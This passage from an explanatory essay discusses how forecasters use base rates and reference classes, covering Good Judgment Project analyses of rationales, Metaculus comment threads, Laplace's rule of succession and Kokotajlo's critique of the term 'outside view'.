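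| Inside View | Discussion of this case only, without precedents | dropped | −0.027 |

Statistical reasoning may still be related to accuracy despite its tiny coefficients. A rationale with a base rate should score high on Statistical Reasoning and low on Inside View, so the regression may attribute the link with accuracy to either measure. None of the analytical patterns, which include Statistical Reasoning and Analogies, correlated negatively with accuracy when taken alone.

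In this study, the Inside View result best supports the usual advice. Forecasters who more often discussed only the case at hand were less accurate over a season, and the coefficient was similar (−0.032) in an ordinary regression that also included length. For single forecasts, however, the pattern did not help predict accuracy.

The older comparison-class classifier shows a similar difference. When Karvetski and colleagues ran it on the same rationales, its correlation with a forecaster's accuracy was .28, the highest of the older text measures. For single forecasts, none of those measures correlated above .03. Luck strongly affects the score of a single forecast, which lowers all the correlations, but the language model's combined score still reached .19. Writing about base rates seems to be a better sign of a good forecaster than of a good forecast. This may be because the season score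 rewards updating, while the score for single forecasts covers only the first answer. People who look up base rates may be more likely to come back and revise.

To test cause and effect more directly, Karvetski and colleagues compared two groups of newcomers whom the project had randomly assigned, 214 to training and 199 to no training. The trained newcomers showed more statistical reasoning, even after adjusting for their longer rationales. But over the three years combined, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so this is another case in which forecasters wrote more about past data without a clear gain in accuracy. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it included less active forecasters than the project's own analysis of training, which did find a benefit.

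### What readers rewarded

In the fourth year, the project also asked other forecasters who had already forecast the same questions to rate the usefulness of selected rationales from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the rationale made no use of CHAMPS KNOW, the training checklist, and a 5 meant "great integration" of it. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings each.

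Readers' average rating of a rationale had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of the forecast, but .62 with the rationale's length, measured as the square root of the word count. Length had almost no correlation with accuracy in this sample (−.03). Readers also gave higher ratings to rationales made up mostly of checkable facts (a correlation of .64).

Readers gave explanations little extra credit for using base rates, even though comparison classes come first on the checklist. In a regression predicting the ratings, an explanation's length had a coefficient of 0.179, while a pattern covering past trends, the last occurrence of an event and historical precedents had a coefficient of 0.022. Statistical Reasoning dropped out of the regression. Readers also didn't agree closely, and the average correlation between two readers' ratings was .33.

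The language model did better on these rationales, with a correlation of .23, but its prompt included the forecaster's probability, which the readers could not see. The model could therefore detect when someone described an event as unlikely and then gave it 70%, and agreement between the text and the probability was its strongest positive sign of accuracy. Readers were better at judging people than single forecasts. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the correlation between readers' average rating and accuracy was .40. The model's correlation was .50, but the difference was not statistically significant.

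The .07 correlation may also be unusually low. Karvetski and colleagues repeated the comparison with 42,809 rationales from a later study, in which participants rated how much each explanation helped them update their own forecasts. Those ratings correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the model's .16. The questions, forecasters and rating scale all differed, so it is hard to say why these readers did better. They too tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a correlation of .53.

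## How "What's the base rate?" is used in comment threads

In the summer of 2025 Metaculus ran a tournament with prizes for comments as well as forecasts, and it asked users whether anyone would win the maximum $750 for comments. The question page, Metaculus' *Will a participant reach the $750 comment prize cap*, gives a base rate as one argument for yes, since the top comment writer had reliably reached the cap in the past. The arguments for no include at least four serious competitors and an unusually high cap, and in the end no one reached it.

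A commenter who asks "What's the base rate?" on a question like this wants a count, such as how many earlier tournaments had a winner who reached the cap. The count becomes the proposed starting number, and anyone whose forecast is far from it has to explain why. If the top commenter had reached the cap in four of the last five tournaments, someone forecasting 20% would need to argue that the new competitors make a large difference. Anyone can ask the question in a few seconds without knowing the subject, but finding a good answer can take an hour of searching.

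Nobody seems to have published a count of how often commenters ask "What's the base rate?", so individual exchanges can show how people use the question but not how common it is. The nearest figure is from the Good Judgment Project, where trained forecasters ticked the comparison-class box on about 9% of their explanations.

Metaculus doesn't tell commenters to cite base rates. Its *Community Guidelines* ask them to be useful, informative and on topic, and to avoid too much editorializing. At the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a similar site that has since closed, *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast* (Tolchard, 2022) told new users to start with base rates and suggested including them in the rationale.

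Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate forecaster in one of that site's tournaments, describes such a challenge in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*. When a question had little data, he sometimes used the average of recent months as his starting point. Other forecasters told him this wasn't a true base rate. He agreed, and began writing out his steps. A mentor had also advised him to use the base rate as his first forecast and update from there.

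Many people object, usually saying that the reference class or the period is wrong, that conditions have changed, or that nothing comparable has ever happened.

### "That's the wrong reference class"

Beck compares his example of North Korean missile tests with hair color. If 5% of a population has red hair, picking a person at random guarantees exactly a 5% chance of getting a redhead. Nobody draws next year at random from the past 50 years of North Korean history, so a commenter can always argue that next year is more like some of those years than others.

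The logician John Venn described the general problem in 1876, in a passage that Beck quotes. Every event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, none of which is the one proper class. A forecaster estimating the chance of a civil war in the United States could count all civil wars, or only those in countries that resemble the United States in some way. Venn thought a narrower class was better in principle because its members are more like the event being forecast, but a class that is too narrow has too few members to give a reliable rate.

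A very broad reference class, such as all questions about AI, can be almost useless for forecasting. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, calculated the accuracy of forecasting each yes-or-no question from how earlier questions in the same Metaculus category had turned out. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.247 across all questions and 0.248 for questions about AI, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

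A narrow reference class can hide the forecaster's opinion. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes an article that put Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 election at 3%. The article's reference class was candidates who are good with the media but could never be president. Candidates who could never be president always lose, so the writer had assumed the answer when choosing the class.

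The usual reply is to ask the objector to name a better class and count the cases in it. This is fair, because someone who rejects every class can use only the inside view. But choosing a better class still requires judging which cases are similar. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, makes this point, with the joke that it starts to look like "inside-views all the way down".

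Beck suggests comparing the rates from several classes and combining them. Tolchard's guide does something similar with an invented political party that has won 55% of national elections in its history but only 30% in the past decade. A forecaster might start at 80% because the party has plenty of money and weak opponents. Both base rates, though 25 points apart, show that this is too high, so the forecaster might drop to about 50%. Good polls and a scandal on the other side could then justify going back up to between 55% and 65%.

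### "That's the wrong period"

Tolchard's two rates come from the same party over different periods, and Beck's inflation example has the same problem. The base rate for US inflation above 5% was about 21% over 73 years but zero over the last 30.

The rule of succession, the common remedy for a rate of zero, gives a probability of

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

for an event that happened s times in n trials. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived it by assuming that, before any data come in, every possible value of the yearly chance p is equally likely. The probability of seeing n years without the event is then (1 − p)ⁿ for each p. Weighting each p by that probability gives an average of

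∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 30 years without high inflation this is 1/32, or about 3%. For 15 years out of 73 it is 16/75, which is still about 21%. The rule removes the zero, but a commenter still has to say why the 1970s should or shouldn't count.

The rule also depends on what the forecaster treats as one trial. In a thread under *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession*, which applies the rule to unsolved mathematical conjectures, a commenter objected that one could just as well use days, months or Martian years. The author answered that the choice hardly matters in practice. For a conjecture that has been open for 20 years, another comment gives a 4.5% chance of a solution in the next year with yearly trials and 4.8% with monthly ones.

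That answer holds for long records but not for short ones. The table extends the calculation to daily trials and to a one-year record. Each figure is the chance that the event happens in the next year if it has not happened so far.

| Length of record | Yearly trials | Monthly trials | Daily trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 1 year | 33% | 59% | 63% |

On the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, a user profile named after Laplace applied the daily version to any question. Its page describes a "human-enabled statistical 'bot'", meaning that a person entered the numbers. The daily version tends to give high estimates when there are few past events, because it adds a whole imaginary event to the record but only two imaginary days. For the earlier invented example of 6 events in 30 years, it gives about 5.6% for the next three months, compared with 4.9% from the constant-rate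 formula. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil propose a modified rule whose answer doesn't depend on the unit of time.

When two commenters disagree about which years to count, it helps to ask why each chose their starting year. A change in how a central bank sets interest rates is a reason to leave out earlier years, but starting just after the last bad year to exclude it guarantees a low rate.

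### "Conditions have changed"

This reply applies Beck's test for moving far from the base rate. He advises forecasters to stay close to it when unsure, because a historical frequency reflects causes nobody has thought to list, and some of those causes will persist after an obvious change.

That caution can lead to serious errors, as it did with inflation. Average US consumer prices were about 8% higher in 2022 than in 2021. In one Metaculus question, forecasters predicted the highest annualized rate of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, that the US would record in 2021. The answer was above 6.5%, the top of the range on the question page. Beck admits that he missed the surge and links to a comment he made at the time on a Metaculus question about 2022 inflation.

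The surge was about seven times as probable under the 73-year rate (21%) as under the 30-year rate (3%), so the result is evidence against the shorter record more than against base rates in general. Someone who started at 21% could have reached a high forecast with moderately strong evidence. But Beck picked this example knowing how it ended, and one case isn't enough to decide how long a record to use.

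People often claim that conditions have changed, so a sceptic can ask for the base rate of that claim too. Bryan Caplan does this on Econlib, where he argues that almost all predictions of specific major disasters fail. In 2013, when others thought high unemployment was a "new normal", he bet the economist Tyler Cowen that the US rate would fall below 5% by 2033. Two years later he was close to winning. Caplan's rule would have worked badly for inflation in 2021, but he can accept an occasional large miss if most alarms are false. Whether that is sensible depends on how a forecaster is scored and what the forecast is for.

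In other cases the base rate is changing. *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024) describes a survey by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Between December 2023 and February 2024, more than 50 superforecasters wrote over 750 comments about where the virus came from. They often started from the history of pandemics that began in animals and the history of laboratory leaks. But they noted that a warming climate and people moving into wild areas are changing the rate of pandemics from animals. They also thought the rate of leaks from modern laboratories was not yet well established, because CRISPR gene editing was only 12 years old.

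The group initially gave a natural origin a 73% probability and a research-related accident 25%. The figure for a natural origin fell to 67% after the client who commissioned the survey sent questions and a reading list covering both sides. It rose again as the forecasters discussed genetic studies and the base rates of animal-to-human infection, and ended at 74%, with 25% for an accident and 1% for anything else. Ten of the 54 people who gave probabilities still thought an accident was the most likely cause.

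Uncertainty about the laboratory rate matters a great deal here because the prior odds are one rate divided by the other. If a forecaster at 74% and 25% decided that research accidents start pandemics twice as often as they had assumed, and changed nothing else, their 25% for a research accident would rise to about 40% and their 74% would fall to about 59%. Good Judgment gives no figure for either rate, so readers can't tell how much of the group's 25% depends on the laboratory rate its forecasters assumed.

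The superforecasters mostly agreed about how often animal viruses infect people. They disagreed more about whether Chinese officials' secrecy was a sign of a cover-up or just how an authoritarian government behaves in any crisis. One could try to treat this as another base-rate question and count how often such governments conceal information about crises they didn't cause, which would at least show how much weight secrecy deserves as evidence.

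### "Nothing like this has ever happened"

The rule of succession gives a number even for an event with no precedent, and commenters sometimes use it to answer this objection. But with no data at all it gives 1/2, which is far too high for most dramatic events. Its estimate can also be far too low. In the thread about mathematical conjectures, the commenter who objected to the choice of trials also pointed out that the rule would badly misjudge human life expectancy. A 90-year-old has survived 90 years, so the rule gives a 1/92 chance, about 1%, of death in the next year. The real figure, which we know from counting deaths among other 90-year-olds, is above 10%. The rule is best used when there is no such group to count.

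Questions about AI often raise this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo opens *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) with someone's claim that AGI takeoff can only be understood through the outside view because no one has ever seen one. AGI is AI with general human-level ability, and takeoff is its rapid improvement from there. Kokotajlo thinks the claim is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many past takeoffs to count.

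A forecaster can widen the reference class, for example by counting how often other technologies have transformed the economy. Kokotajlo cites the researcher Tom Davidson's four reference classes for transformative AI as an example of an appeal to the outside view backed by data. In other conversations, Kokotajlo found that people who called something unlikely "on the outside view" only meant that it sounded strange.

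### Kokotajlo's objection to "outside view"

In 2019 Kokotajlo urged people to use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". Two years later he thought the term was doing more harm than good. He listed the things people called an outside view, drawing on his memories of hundreds of conversations. The list included reference classes, but also extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He put one well-known model of AI timelines on both this list and his list of inside views, because people had described it as each.

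Kokotajlo mainly worries that these methods gain credibility from research that was about reference classes. Someone who thinks their community is too excited about AI might double their estimate of the time until it arrives and call this the outside view, even though they chose the factor of two by intuition and ignored any bias in the other direction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. He recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead, for example "I'm deferring to the markets" or "this is a wild guess".

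In a critical review below the post, one reader argues that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful word, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". The reviewer would rather people consider what they mean by "outside view" and ask others what they mean by it. The reviewer also says that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan that tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo calls the milder advice sensible but stands by his stronger version, noting that other people had found the slogan helpful, though he and the reviewer both offer only anecdotes.

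Another commenter agrees that the label can make weak reasoning sound stronger than it is, but still finds the two categories useful. They describe outside-view reasoning as looking for patterns and inside-view reasoning as looking for mechanisms, and consider neither better by definition. This is a reasonable defense of the distinction, though it means dropping the claim that an outside view deserves extra trust.

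Kokotajlo's objection applies less to "What's the base rate?" because a proper answer includes a count that others can check. The question helps only if people insist on that count. If someone answers "pretty low" and nobody asks for the count, they have presented an intuition as if it were a statistic.

### Why the explanations are often so short

Forecasters have limited time and many questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* told participants to expect to spend "several minutes every week" reading questions and updating forecasts, and asked for short rationales. Chris Adams, whose rationale RAND chose as the best of one month, worked through his forecasts on Friday afternoons and updated them every two weeks. Finding the cases for a base rate and deciding which ones count can take a whole afternoon, even though the result takes only a few words to write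 down.

Forecasters also earn money and rankings mostly for accuracy. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize pool by forecasting performance and only sometimes pays for other contributions, such as comments. When forecasters compete for shares of a fixed pool, publishing a good reference class before the question closes helps their rivals, so those who want to win have a reason to submit a probability without sharing the analysis behind it.

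Metaculus has tried several ways to reward explanations. In *The AI Fermi Prize* (2019), it promised to judge people by the quality of their contributions, and someone with only a handful of comments could win. Individual comments earned cash in a series of questions with the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell series* reports that katifish received only part of the prize for a ninth-place comment because that part brought katifish's total to the $1,500 limit. Metaculus also has a "Changed my mind" button, which christian (2023), in *christian's Quick takes*, presents as a way to tell other forecasters that their comments are valuable.

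Metaculus also awards medals for comments, according to its *Medals FAQ*. The ranking uses an h-index, a measure borrowed from scientific publishing, according to *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*. A score of 10 requires at least ten comments with at least ten upvotes each. Someone who writes only one comment would score 1 even if it received 100 upvotes, so the system favors people who comment often. Scores also depend on what readers like, and readers in the Good Judgment Project rated longer explanations higher but gave little extra credit for base rates.
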